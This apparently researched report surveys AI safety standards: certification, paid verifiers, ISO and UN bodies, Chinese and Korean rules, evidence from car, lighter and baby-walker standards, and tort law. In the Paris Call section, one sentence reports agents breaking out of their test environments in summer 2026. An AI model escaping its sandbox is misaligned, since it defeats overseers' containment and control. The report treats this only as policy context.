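The UL mark on a lamp is voluntary under federal law, but large retailers may refuse to stock products without it. Local electrical codes often require equipment that a recognised laboratory has tested, and federal workplace rules do the same for many kinds of electrical equipment. UL also sends inspectors back to factories to check that the lamps on the production line match the one it tested.

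An AI certificate has little of this support so far. No building inspector checks a hospital's chatbot, and few buyers know what a certificate covers. Repeat inspections would also have to work differently, because a developer can change its model overnight without changing a production line. A certifier could require the developer to report every update and rerun a fixed set of tests, and could withdraw the mark if the results got worse.

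### Licensed verifiers

Independent verification organisations would give private testing legal force. Under the usual proposal, the government sets safety goals and licenses private bodies to check whether companies meet them. Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed a version in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019). The private bodies would compete to find better and cheaper ways of regulating, and the government would revoke the licence of any that failed to achieve the goals. The MONITOR and FRONTIER bills rely on independent verifiers, and Amodei's plan would also allow licensed private auditors.

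The main advantage of licensed private verifiers is expertise, because they can pay engineers much more than the government can and hire them in weeks. They can also update their tests without a formal rulemaking each time. Their numbers could grow with the industry, which would ease the staffing problem CAISI would face if it had to test every model itself. An administration would also find it somewhat harder to use them against a company it disliked, though it would still control their licences.

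The main worry is that a developer would choose and pay its own verifier. Suppose six developers each pay $10 million a year for verification, and one firm works for three of them. If the firm fails a client's model and that client leaves, it loses a third of its income. Even an honest firm could be swayed by this, because most of its decisions will be judgement calls, such as whether a test was hard enough.

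A large field experiment suggests that the worry is justified and that better rules can help. Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied 473 plants over two years. Under the normal system, auditors routinely reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher.

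For about half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other engineers repeat some measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants they audited cut their pollution.

An AI verification law could copy all of these measures. Developers could pay into a fund, the regulator could assign the verifiers, and CAISI could rerun a sample of their tests. The comparison is imperfect because the Indian auditors were measuring something with a clear legal limit. When no limit exists, a verifier can give a generous answer without saying anything false, and a second measurement won't expose it. There may also be too few capable AI verifiers to assign them at random, especially if many of their staff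 hope to work for the developers.

The current American arrangement has none of these protections. In September 2026 six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. In December they agreed that each company would form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and have minimum internal standards for its controls by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

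Each company therefore hires its own auditor, a month before its minimum standards have to be in place. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. They may still find serious problems, particularly if the companies give them good access. But a company that dislikes its auditor's findings can hire a different auditor the following year.

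## What can international bodies and other countries contribute?

If thirty countries each write a slightly different test for the same talking toy, the toy has to pass all thirty to be sold everywhere, and a small maker may give up on most of the markets. International bodies exist largely to prevent this. Few of them can force anyone to comply, but countries often write their texts into national rules. For AI, the main body is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42), a joint committee of ISO and the IEC.

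### How SC 42 works

ISO and the IEC created the SC 42 committee in 2017, and the American National Standards Institute runs its secretariat. Its members are national standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN, and each has one vote. ISO also lists "liaison" organisations, including the European Commission, Consumers International and MLCommons, which can take part in the work but not vote.

ISO's guide to voting sets out the stages:

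| Stage | What happens | What it takes to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Members vote for three months on whether to start | A majority, and experts from at least five members |
| Drafting | A working group writes the text | Agreement among the experts |
| Committee | National members comment, often on several drafts | Consensus |
| Enquiry | All ISO members can comment and vote for three months | Two-thirds of the committee's participating members in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
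| Approval | Members take a final yes-or-no vote over two months | The same as for the enquiry |

A text can get the required two-thirds of votes in favour and still fail, because no more than a quarter of votes can be against it. If 36 participating members vote and nobody else does, ten countries can stop the text even if the other 26 support it.

An old planning tool from ISO allows three years for a normal standard and two for an accelerated one. In April 2024, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024) agreed a 36-month timetable for amending its AI vocabulary to cover generative AI. The committee planned to publish the amendment in October 2026, almost four years after ChatGPT came out.

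### Why Europe didn't simply adopt the international texts

National bodies can adopt an ISO standard as their own, according to ISO's guide for delegates. China, for example, has adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as a recommended national standard. In Europe, CEN and CENELEC can turn an international text into a European standard, which their members must then publish nationally, withdrawing any conflicting standard. SC 42's AI vocabulary became a European standard this way, and also a British one because BSI stayed in CEN and CENELEC after Britain left the EU.

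A European standard doesn't automatically support the AI Act, though. The Commission ordered EN 18286 because the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 didn't match the Act's. For example, ISO's general standard on risk management defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, usually the organisation's own, while the Act defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity.

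A lawsuit by rejected applicants is a risk, in ISO's sense, to the maker of a hiring program. The maker could deal with that risk by buying insurance, which would do nothing for the applicants. ISO/IEC 42001 does require companies to assess how their AI affects people, but it leaves them largely free to decide what to do about the results.

### The trade-law reason

Governments also have a legal reason to start from international standards. Under the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, they must base technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for achieving a legitimate aim such as protecting health. A regulation that pursues such an aim and follows the international standard is presumed not to create an unnecessary obstacle to trade.

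The EU lost a case on this point in 2002. It had reserved the name "sardines" for a single species, found mainly in European waters. An international food standard let sellers use the name for other species if they added a qualifier, as in "Pacific sardines". Peru, which exports one of those species, showed that the international standard would have protected consumers well enough.

A country that disliked the AI Act could try the same argument with SC 42's standards. The EU could reply that a standard with a different definition of risk wouldn't protect fundamental rights. But the EU's own draft on risk management also lets each provider decide how much risk is acceptable, which weakens that reply.

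This threat is fairly weak in practice. The agreement covers goods, so it clearly applies to a toy or a robot arm, but an online chatbot is probably a service, and the WTO's rules on services are looser. The WTO's appeals body has also had too few judges to hear cases since December 2019, so a government that loses can usually block the ruling by appealing.

### Binding rules for driverless vehicles

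The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body, can go further than ISO because its members are governments and its texts can become binding. On 24 June 2026 it approved the first global rules for fully automated driving, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported.

CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that manufacturers will need an audited safety management system, credible tests and evidence that the driving system "poses no unreasonable risk". They must also keep monitoring the vehicles on the road and record safety data. According to session reports quoted in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on pass/fail tests.

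The rules' benchmark is a "competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). This is stricter than the average driver in Waymo's comparison, but careful drivers have no known crash rate, so authorities will probably have to judge how the car behaves in particular situations.

Even small definitions were hard to settle. The advocacy group Sentient Futures proposed counting animals as road users. Some experts then asked whether a car would have to respond to insects, and the drafters put off the decision.

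The forum adopted the same rules under two treaties, with very different effects:

- **The 1958 agreement** has 62 parties, including the EU, Britain and Japan. Once one of them approves a vehicle under the rules, the manufacturer can sell it in the others without further checks.
- **The 1998 agreement** includes the United States, China and Canada, and has no mutual recognition. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each party should start a national process to adopt some or all of the rules, or explain in writing why it can't. The American vote may therefore change nothing on American roads.

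In early December 2026, the version under the 1958 agreement was not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on 30 July, and it is adopted unless more than a fifth of the 62 parties (at least 13) object within six months. The rules should take effect at the end of January 2027.

The official guidance on how to interpret them will come later and may be adopted in March, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). A few manufacturers are ready to apply, so some authorities may have to assess a safety case before the authorities have agreed on what a good one looks like.

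NHTSA says the draft took five years of work, even though the forum had advantages that a similar body for chatbots would lack. Governments already approved cars, test tracks already existed, and a driving system performs only one task.

### China

China has mandatory national standards, whose codes begin with GB, and recommended ones, whose codes begin with GB/T. Recommended standards are voluntary, but a Chinese regulator may still expect companies to follow them.

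China's mandatory standard GB 45438-2025 has applied to AI-generated content since September 2025. On an image, the visible label must be at least 5% as high as the image's shortest side. On a video, it must appear at the start for at least two seconds. The file must also carry hidden data that identify the provider. The visible label is easier to check than what most AI standards require, because an inspector could do it with a ruler and a stopwatch.

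The recommended standard GB/T 45654-2025 covers the security of generative AI services. It developed from a 2024 technical document that set pass marks for chatbots. At least 90% of sampled answers had to be acceptable. The chatbot also had to refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

China's standard sets numerical limits, which the European drafts do not, and it even penalises excessive refusals. But this precision doesn't necessarily make it a good standard. Its list of unacceptable content starts with violations of "core socialist values", so a chatbot can fail for giving a truthful answer about politics. Its 90% pass mark would also be far too low for a hazard such as encouraging self-harm, since it allows 100 bad answers in 1,000.

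China regulates companion chatbots through administrative rules. In December 2025 its internet regulator published draft measures for "human-like" AI services, which imitate a personality and interact with users emotionally. The draft required a reminder to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and a guardian's consent before a child could use a service for emotional companionship. It also banned designing a service to make users dependent on it.

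The draft required a human to take over the conversation and notify a guardian or emergency contact if a user explicitly mentioned suicide. California's law requires much less. But human takeovers could require a lot of staff, since many of the flagged conversations would probably be false alarms.

China is also turning the UN driving rules into its own, more detailed requirements. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that mandatory standards will cover Level 3 systems, where a person must be ready to take over, and Level 4 systems, which need no such person within set conditions. *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (Wang, 2026) reports that the draft was awaiting approval in June and includes standard test scenarios and user training to prevent overreliance.

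### Britain and South Korea

Britain's Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025 contains no AI requirements, but it lets ministers write safety rules for physical products, including the software in them. Ministers could use it to regulate what a talking toy may tell a child, but not to regulate a chatbot that is only an app. They can also accept products that meet the matching EU rules, which would spare manufacturers a second set of tests.

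The British product safety regulator, OPSS (2024), commissioned a study of AI in consumer products that found "limited evidence of concrete harms" and called many of the risks theoretical. The study used only published material and ended in September 2024, before the toy tests and the lawsuit over Adam Raine's death. Its finding was a fair reason not to rush at the time, but these later events make it a weak one now.

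South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Companies that offer "high-impact" AI, for example in health care or hiring, must manage its risks, keep it under human supervision and be able to explain its results. Providers must also tell people when they are using generative AI. The act is broad, like the EU's, and needs detailed guidance or standards. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, which is probably less than a large developer would spend on one round of serious testing.

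### Government AI safety institutes

Several governments have set up institutes that test advanced models, such as CAISI in the United States and the AI Security Institute in Britain. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) proposes that they help to write standards, in three overlapping groups:

| Group | Speed | Legitimacy | Expertise | Suitable work |
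|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allied countries that signed the 2024 Seoul Declaration on AI | High | Low | High | Safety limits for advanced models |
| The United States and China, perhaps with those allies | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| SC 42's broad membership | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpreting models |

The ratings are the paper's judgements, and its "low" for SC 42's expertise seems harsh, since companies send the committee many engineers. But few committee members have tested whether an unreleased model can help someone make a weapon. The institutes have done such tests, and they could publish their methods for free because, unlike ISO, they don't depend on selling standards.

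International bodies and other countries might help most by checking test methods, as laboratories did for the helmet rule. Several institutes could run the same test on the same model and compare results. If one found that safeguards failed 2% of the time and another found 8%, the method would need more work before SC 42 wrote it into a standard.

Politics could limit what the institutes contribute, because they answer to governments that can change their priorities or close them. A developer might also distrust a test run by a rival country's institute, particularly if the test required access to the model's files.

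### What the Paris Call commits its signers to

On 9 November 2026, governments and companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six governments and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments, including Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, and nine companies. Neither list included the United States, China, Google or Meta.

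The signers promise a common framework for evaluating advanced models, supported by shared technical standards. They also agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format in a shared public repository. This would be an improvement because developers currently report results in ways that are hard to compare.

The strongest wording is a promise of "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised. No such standard yet limits how an advanced model may behave, so for now the promise requires very little. Developers also promise to be able to shut down their models, even during training and internal use. This would cover incidents like those in the summer of 2026, when agents broke out of their test environments.

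Other commitments have large loopholes. Developers will support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the signers agree only to explore whether a mechanism for cooperating on incidents would help. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the call is too weak. The criticism is fair, since the text contains no deadlines, risk limits or penalties.

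### Common tests, different limits

The strongest argument for common standards is cost. If a test costs €200,000 and five markets each require their own version, a company pays €1 million to learn roughly the same thing five times. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) argues that consistent rules also help new companies enter the market and make it harder for multinationals to seek out the weakest regulator. Google's charitable arm funded the report, and Google would benefit from having fewer rules to follow, but smaller companies probably have more to gain.

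The drawbacks are delay and weak compromises. A three-year process suits helmets better than chatbots, which change faster, and a text that needs approval from three-quarters of the voting countries may leave out whatever they disagree on. Governments also compete to get their own companies' methods into the standards. Still, China and the United States wrote the driving rules together during a bitter technology rivalry, perhaps because both want cars to be safe.

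Countries will find it much harder to agree on what a chatbot may say about politics. They don't need to agree, because they can share a method of measurement and set their own limits. A laboratory in Seoul and one in London could use the same hour-long test conversations to measure how often a chatbot encourages self-harm, even if one government allowed one failure in 1,000 and the other allowed one in 10,000. Sharing tests on weapons would be harder, since each country would have to show the others questions it has good reason to keep secret.

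## Have safety standards for other products reduced injuries?

Safety standards have almost certainly prevented many deaths and injuries, but it is hard to say how many because products also improve for other reasons and people may take less care when they feel safer. Some of the best evidence comes from standards for cars, medicine bottles, cigarette lighters and baby walkers.

### Cars

American cars and light trucks have had to meet federal safety standards since 1968. *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS for Passenger Cars* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024), a study for the regulator NHTSA, estimates that technologies linked to those standards saved more than 860,000 lives by 2019. It puts the cost at about $1 trillion, including fuel to carry the extra weight, and the benefits at $17.3 trillion. Most of the benefits are the value placed on life and health, while $3.7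 trillion comes from avoiding medical bills, lost work and other economic losses.

NHTSA measures a technology's effect by comparing vehicles built just before carmakers introduced it with those built just after. This works well because the two groups are otherwise similar. But the comparison can't show what carmakers would have done without the standard, so Simons and colleagues have to make an assumption. If 30% of cars had a technology before NHTSA proposed a rule and all of them had it later, they credit the rule with putting it in the other 70% of cars. If carmakers would have reached 80% on their own, the rule deserves credit for only 20% of cars.

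On this assumption, the standards themselves saved 552,174 lives, or 64% of the total. NHTSA's press release, *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives*, credits them with all 860,000.

Seat belts account for more than half of the lives saved up to 2012, according to The Regulatory Review's *Safety Standards Make an Impact* (2015). Fewer than 15% of people wore them in 1983, but over 80% did in 2007. The standard put belts in cars, but state laws and publicity campaigns did much to get people to wear them.

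### Do drivers cancel out the gain?

In *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, the economist Sam Peltzman (1975) argued that safer cars encourage riskier driving, and found evidence of more risk-taking after the federal standards began. According to a critique by Robertson (1977), Peltzman concluded that extra deaths among pedestrians and others outside the car had offset the gain for people inside it.

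Suppose crashes kill 1,000 people in cars and 200 pedestrians a year, and a new device cuts the risk of death for people in cars by 40%. If drivers then have 10% more crashes, 660 people in cars and 220 pedestrians die. More pedestrians die than before, but total deaths still fall from 1,200 to 880. Crashes would have to rise by 50% to cancel out the device's benefit.

Later studies mostly found less extra risk-taking by drivers than Peltzman did. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some, but the direct benefits of the safety devices seemed to "swamp" it. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's model with better data and found little or none.

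*Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* found a complete offset among Formula One drivers between 1963 and 1973, but racing drivers have an unusually strong reason to turn extra safety into speed. In Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman called his original study "a primitive piece of work" and said the remaining debate was about the size of the effect.

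### Medicine bottles and lighters

The evidence on child-resistant caps is more mixed. *Effect of Safety Packaging on Aspirin Ingestion by Children* compared poisonings before the American rule with those two or three years later, and estimated that the caps had reduced cases involving baby aspirin by 45% to 55%. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Child-Resistant Packaging a Proven Lifesaver* (1996), a later study credited the caps with a 45% fall in children's deaths from prescription drugs, or about 460 lives saved since 1974. That study was by an employee of the CPSC, which enforces the rule.

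In *Consumer Behavior and the Safety Effects of Product Safety Regulation* (1985), the economist W. Kip Viscusi found no downward shift in poisonings from products required to have child-resistant caps, and more poisonings from related products without them. He thought parents had become less careful, partly because they trusted the caps and partly because they left off caps that were awkward to use.

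These studies measured different things. A simple before-and-after comparison counts any fall that was already under way as an effect of the cap, whereas Viscusi looked for a change in the trend. The caps probably helped, since slowing a child down gives an adult time to step in, but the early estimates may be too high. Viscusi's explanation also fits a later study described in Pharmacy Times' *Medications removed from packaging pose risk to young children*, in which an adult had already taken the medicine out of its packaging in 51.5% of cases involving prescription drugs.

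Viscusi reached a much more favourable conclusion about cigarette lighters. Since 1994, disposable lighters have had to pass a test in which at least 85% of children under five are unable to operate them. Viscusi and Dalafave (2022), in *The Broad Impacts of Disposable Lighter Safety Regulations*, estimate that the rule cut injuries from lighters in this age group by 71%. They used the trend in adult injuries to account for other changes, such as the decline in smoking.

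Parents also became less careful with lighters. But in an earlier trial, only 5% of children could work the safer lighter, while 38% could work an ordinary one, so the device more than made up for the lost caution. The 71% figure is uncertain, however, because the injury rate for young children had more than tripled between 1990 and 1993, while the adult rate rose by 38%. If 1993 was an unusually bad year for children, part of the later fall would have happened anyway.

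### Baby walkers

A baby walker is a seat on wheels that lets a baby move around before it can walk. Babies sometimes fall down the stairs in them. CPSC estimated that American emergency rooms treated 25,700 children under 15 months for walker injuries in 1992. Warnings had limited effect. *Babywalker-related injuries continue despite warning labels and public education* found that 59% of the parents had known of the dangers before their child was hurt, and 32% of the families used the walker again afterwards.

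In 1997 the private standards body ASTM added a stair-fall test to its voluntary standard for infant walkers. CPSC's *Safety Standard for Infant Walkers* (2009) describes how a tester puts a dummy in the walker and uses a falling weight to pull the walker towards the edge of a hardwood table. The walker fails if it goes over the edge.

By 2005 there were about 2,600 baby walker injuries a year, a decline of about 90%. However, the number of walkers in use had dropped by 55% since 1996, which suggests that injuries per walker fell by roughly three-quarters, although the two figures don't cover exactly the same years. Other changes, such as more careful parents, may explain part of that decline, but most of it was in the type of accident that the test covers.

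The standard became binding in 2010. *Infant Walker–Related Injuries in the United States*, by Sims, Chounthirath and colleagues, found that average annual injuries were 22.7% lower in the next four years than in the previous four. The study had no comparison group, and it notes that fewer families were using walkers. Most of the decline in injuries had come earlier, under the voluntary standard.

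The binding rule still had advantages. CPSC staff believed that three of the seven known suppliers were ignoring the voluntary standard, and the new rule made it easier to stop noncompliant walkers at the border, according to Nationwide Children's Hospital's *Injuries Associated with Infant Walkers Still Sending Children to the Emergency Department* (2018). The agency also tightened the test. The old version was based on an 8-pound walker, although recent models weighed 11 to 14 pounds. It also didn't specify the rope or pulley, so two laboratories could get different results.

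Even a good test doesn't prevent every kind of accident. Of the eight deaths involving baby walkers that the agency knew of between 2004 and 2008, only one appeared to be a stair fall, in a recalled walker that didn't meet the standard. Three babies drowned after rolling into a pool or spa, two of them in certified walkers. When staff tested certified walkers beside pools, the walkers stopped at the edge, but one of the walkers in these accidents had lost a wheel.

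The walker and lighter standards shared several advantages. Regulators knew how children were getting hurt, the tests closely resembled the accidents, and authorities could act against products that failed. Hospitals also counted the injuries, and without those counts nobody could have told whether the tests were working.

### The PIP breast implants

A standard can also fail because nobody checks the product properly. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel it had declared. The German notified body TÜV Rheinland, which had approved PIP's quality system, visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice, but never examined its business records or had the implants inspected.

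PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, admitted telling staff to hide the truth from the inspectors. French officials discovered the fraud in 2010, when they inspected the factory after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures. By then about 300,000 women around the world had the implants.

Checking a company's management system can show that it has sensible procedures, but a dishonest company can ignore those procedures when it makes its products. Testing implants from a hospital, or comparing PIP's gel purchases with its sales, might have exposed the company years earlier. The EU has since required notified bodies to visit medical device makers unannounced and to test samples.

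An AI assessor could similarly run unannounced tests on the version customers use, instead of one the developer supplies. PIP committed fraud, though, so its case provides little evidence about whether management systems help honest companies avoid mistakes.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, a faulty reading from a single sensor caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft but had delegated much of the work to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf.

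During development, Boeing made MCAS more powerful and extended it to lower speeds, but key FAA officials didn't fully understand the change. Boeing also assumed that pilots would respond to a malfunction within seconds. According to a 2020 report by the House transportation committee, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and judged the result catastrophic. Some of the employees working on the FAA's behalf knew this but didn't tell the agency. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents reported undue pressure.

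A regulator has good reason to rely on a product's maker, whose engineers know it best. American airlines had an excellent safety record while the FAA delegated much of its work. The FAA's mistake was to delegate decisions about new software that could crash the aircraft, without making sure that the agency would learn about problems. An AI regulator could let developers run routine tests but test new, dangerous capabilities itself, and protect employees who report problems.

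The crashes also show that incident data help only if someone acts on them. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the aircraft could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime without a fix. The agency warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying, and the second crash happened about three months after the estimate.

### Which of these conditions do AI products meet?

| Condition | Baby walkers | AI products in late 2026 |
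|---|---|---|
| Known hazard | Falls down stairs | Clear for encouragement of self-harm, much less so for emotional dependence |
| Injury data | National estimates from hospitals | Good for driverless cars, poor for chatbots |
| A test that predicts harm | A dummy rolling towards an edge | Many tests, but few that anyone has checked against real injuries |
| Enforcement | Recalls and border checks | Strongest for vehicles, medical devices and toys |

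Driverless cars come closest to meeting all four conditions, because companies must report crashes and police records allow a comparison with human drivers. Makers of medical devices must also report deaths and serious injuries, but a hospital may never realise that a program missed a tumour.

Data on injuries linked to chatbots is much less developed. An emergency room may record that a teenager harmed herself, but the doctor may not know that she had been talking to a chatbot. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database rely heavily on news stories, so researchers can use them to learn what can go wrong but not how often. A rise in entries could mean more harm, more users or more interest from journalists.

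Laws that require AI incidents to be reported leave large gaps. The EU AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems, but for most of those systems the duty won't take practical effect until December 2027, and it won't cover most companion chatbots. California requires developers of the most advanced models to report certain critical incidents to the state, but its law focuses on catastrophic risks, so it usually wouldn't cover an ordinary case of self-harm.

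Better reporting would need to cover both how often a product harms people and how much they use it. If one chatbot has 10 reported injuries in a million conversations and another has 20 in 10 million, the second has more injuries but a rate one-fifth as high. Investigators would also need the conversations themselves, with privacy protections, because a person in distress may have used a chatbot that didn't make things worse.

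The comparison with older products is also weak because chatbots change with each update and people keep finding new ways around their safeguards. Years of injury data on one version may be of little use in predicting injuries from the next.

Cars, lighters and walkers may also make standards look more effective than they are, because researchers can most easily study products whose injuries are common and easy to count. Viscusi examined the CPSC's rules more generally in 1985 and found that any benefit was too small to estimate reliably. The same may be true of many AI standards, especially those for rare disasters or for harms that hospitals don't record.

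## How do standards count in court when an AI system does harm?

Courts mostly treat a standard as evidence, and it seldom decides a case alone. In the United States, a company can win or lose whether or not it met the standard. Under the European Union's new rules on defective products, a court will presume that a product is defective if it breaches a mandatory safety requirement, but departing from a voluntary standard doesn't create that presumption by itself.

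### An invented accident

Suppose a warehouse buys a forklift with an AI emergency brake that uses a camera to recognise people and stop for them. A worker kneels in an aisle to cut the plastic wrap off a pallet. The brake doesn't recognise him as a person, the driver doesn't see him, and the forklift crushes his leg.

An industry committee has published a voluntary standard for these brakes. To pass its test, the forklift must stop in time on at least 99 of 100 drives towards a standing dummy. In one version of the case, the brake stopped it in time on all 100 drives. In the other, the brake did so on only 93, and the maker sold it anyway.

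An American worker usually can't sue his employer over such an accident, because workers' compensation insurance replaces the lawsuit. But he can sue the forklift's maker for negligence, strict product liability, or both.

### Reasonable care and industry custom

In a negligence case, the worker has to show that the maker failed to take reasonable care. Courts look at what other companies do, but they don't let an industry set its own legal duty. The leading case, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), concerned two tugboats that lost their coal barges in a storm. The tugs had no working radios, so their crews missed the weather warnings. Tugs didn't usually carry radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand found the owners negligent, reasoning that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

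If the forklift's brake met the standard, the maker will present its 100 successful stops as evidence of care. The worker can reply that warehouse staff kneel every day and that the maker should have tested for that position. If he can also show that a cheap sensor near the ground would have detected him, a jury could find the maker negligent even though the brake passed every test.

If the brake failed the standard, the worker has better evidence but still has to show that the failure caused his injury. The standard's test uses a standing dummy, so the maker could argue that even a brake that passed would have missed a kneeling person, and that the seven failures therefore didn't cause this accident.

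A new AI standard may also carry less weight than an old engineering one. Hurwitz and Lu point out that custom is persuasive largely because it reflects what an industry has learned over time, and a new standard can reflect little of that.

### When the standard is law

Under a doctrine called negligence per se, a court can treat violating a statute or regulation as careless in itself, but only if the rule was meant to protect people like the victim from the kind of harm that occurred. In *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), a New York court applied this doctrine to someone who travelled at night without the lights the law required. But in *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), the same court held that treating a patient without a licence didn't by itself show that the treatment was careless.

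Negligence per se doesn't apply to a voluntary brake standard. If a regulator made the 99-stop test compulsory, the worker could argue that the maker was negligent per se for selling a brake that stopped only 93 times. The maker would probably answer that the regulator wrote the rule to protect people who are standing.

Whether a court admits a rule as evidence can also depend on whom the rule binds. The federal workplace rule on forklifts has long relied on a private standard from 1969, but the rule binds employers. Hurwitz and Lu found that courts disagree about using workplace rules against manufacturers. Some exclude the rules because manufacturers don't have to follow them, while others admit rules that describe a safety feature of the product.

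### Defective products

Under strict product liability, the worker has to prove a defect but not carelessness. American law recognises three kinds:

- **A manufacturing defect** is a departure from the intended design, such as a camera that a factory worker mounted at the wrong angle. An industry standard is mostly irrelevant here, because the court compares the forklift with the maker's own design.
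- **A design defect** affects every forklift of that model. Depending on the state, the worker may have to show that the risks outweighed the benefits, that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer, or that the brake was less safe than an ordinary user would expect.
- **A warning defect** would exist if the maker should have told buyers that the brake often misses people who are kneeling.

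Standards matter most for defects in design and in instructions or warnings. The best-known summary of the law is section 4 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics. Under section 4, a product that violates an applicable safety statute or regulation is defective with respect to the risks that the rule was meant to reduce. Compliance counts in the maker's favour but doesn't rule out a defect.

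Section 4 covers only statutes and regulations, so it wouldn't settle either version of the forklift case. The voluntary standard would remain ordinary evidence, which the jury would weigh with everything else. A restatement isn't law until a state's courts or legislature adopt it, and some states follow different rules.

### Pennsylvania's exclusion of compliance evidence

In Pennsylvania, a jury deciding whether the brake's design was defective might never hear that the brake met the standard. In *Sullivan v. Werner* (2023), a carpenter fell through the platform of a mobile scaffold, and the manufacturer wanted to show that the scaffold complied with government and industry standards. The state's Supreme Court upheld the decision to exclude that evidence. It reasoned that strict liability is about the product, and that evidence of compliance shifts attention to the maker's conduct and to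 whether a standards body would approve of the design.

This reasoning fits a management-system standard such as ISO/IEC 42001, because a certificate for it is little evidence that this brake can detect a kneeling man. The reasoning is weaker for a performance standard, because stopping in 100 out of 100 tests is a fact about the brake. The maker could perhaps still describe its tests without mentioning that a committee set the pass mark.

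Other courts let juries hear such evidence. In *Covell v. Bell Sports* (2011), a federal appeals court allowed evidence that a bicycle helmet complied with the Consumer Product Safety Commission's rule. The court was predicting how Pennsylvania's courts would develop state law, but *Sullivan* later reached the opposite result. In Illinois, juries can consider compliance, but it doesn't require them to find for the maker. California's Supreme Court held in *Kim v. Toyota* (2018) that a jury may hear about industry custom for limited purposes, such as judging whether an alternative design was feasible.

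### When federal law blocks the lawsuit

Pre-emption can end a case before a jury weighs any evidence. In *Geier v. Honda* (2000), a driver who had hit a tree argued that her 1987 Honda Accord should have had an airbag. The federal standard let carmakers choose between airbags and other automatic restraints, and phased in the requirement over several years. The US Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that her claim conflicted with the standard, because regulators had wanted a mix of devices.

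A federal standard doesn't always block liability claims. Under the vehicle safety statute, complying with a federal standard doesn't exempt a company from ordinary liability. In *Geier*, the conflict arose because the regulator had deliberately left the choice open. Congress can also block claims expressly, as it did for many claims about medical devices approved through the FDA's strictest process.

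The forklift maker can't rely on pre-emption in either version of the case, because a private committee's standard can't displace state law. The maker would have a better argument if a federal agency had adopted a brake rule that deliberately let makers choose between cameras and radar. A claim that the maker should have used radar might then conflict with the agency's plan, though a claim that it trained its camera software on too few images of kneeling people probably wouldn't.

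### What happens in practice

Hurwitz and Lu looked for patterns in 107 technology-related cases. They searched Westlaw, a legal database, for phrases such as "industry standard" near the word "liability", and for the names of standards bodies in cases about product design. They read the results and kept the cases in which standards mattered to the decision.

They conclude that compliance is "almost never conclusive" and that non-compliance is rarely enough by itself. The exceptions mostly come from legislatures. Texas, for example, presumes that a manufacturer isn't liable if its product met the relevant federal safety standard. In *Toyota v. Reavis* (2021), a Texas court let the plaintiffs overcome that presumption with evidence that a federal standard was inadequate. A former Michigan statute went further by shielding makers of FDA-approved drugs from most claims.

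What surprised Hurwitz and Lu most was how often the parties fought over whether a jury should hear about a standard at all. Several of these disputes would matter in the forklift case:

| Dispute | Decision in an earlier case | What it could mean for the forklift |
|---|---|---|
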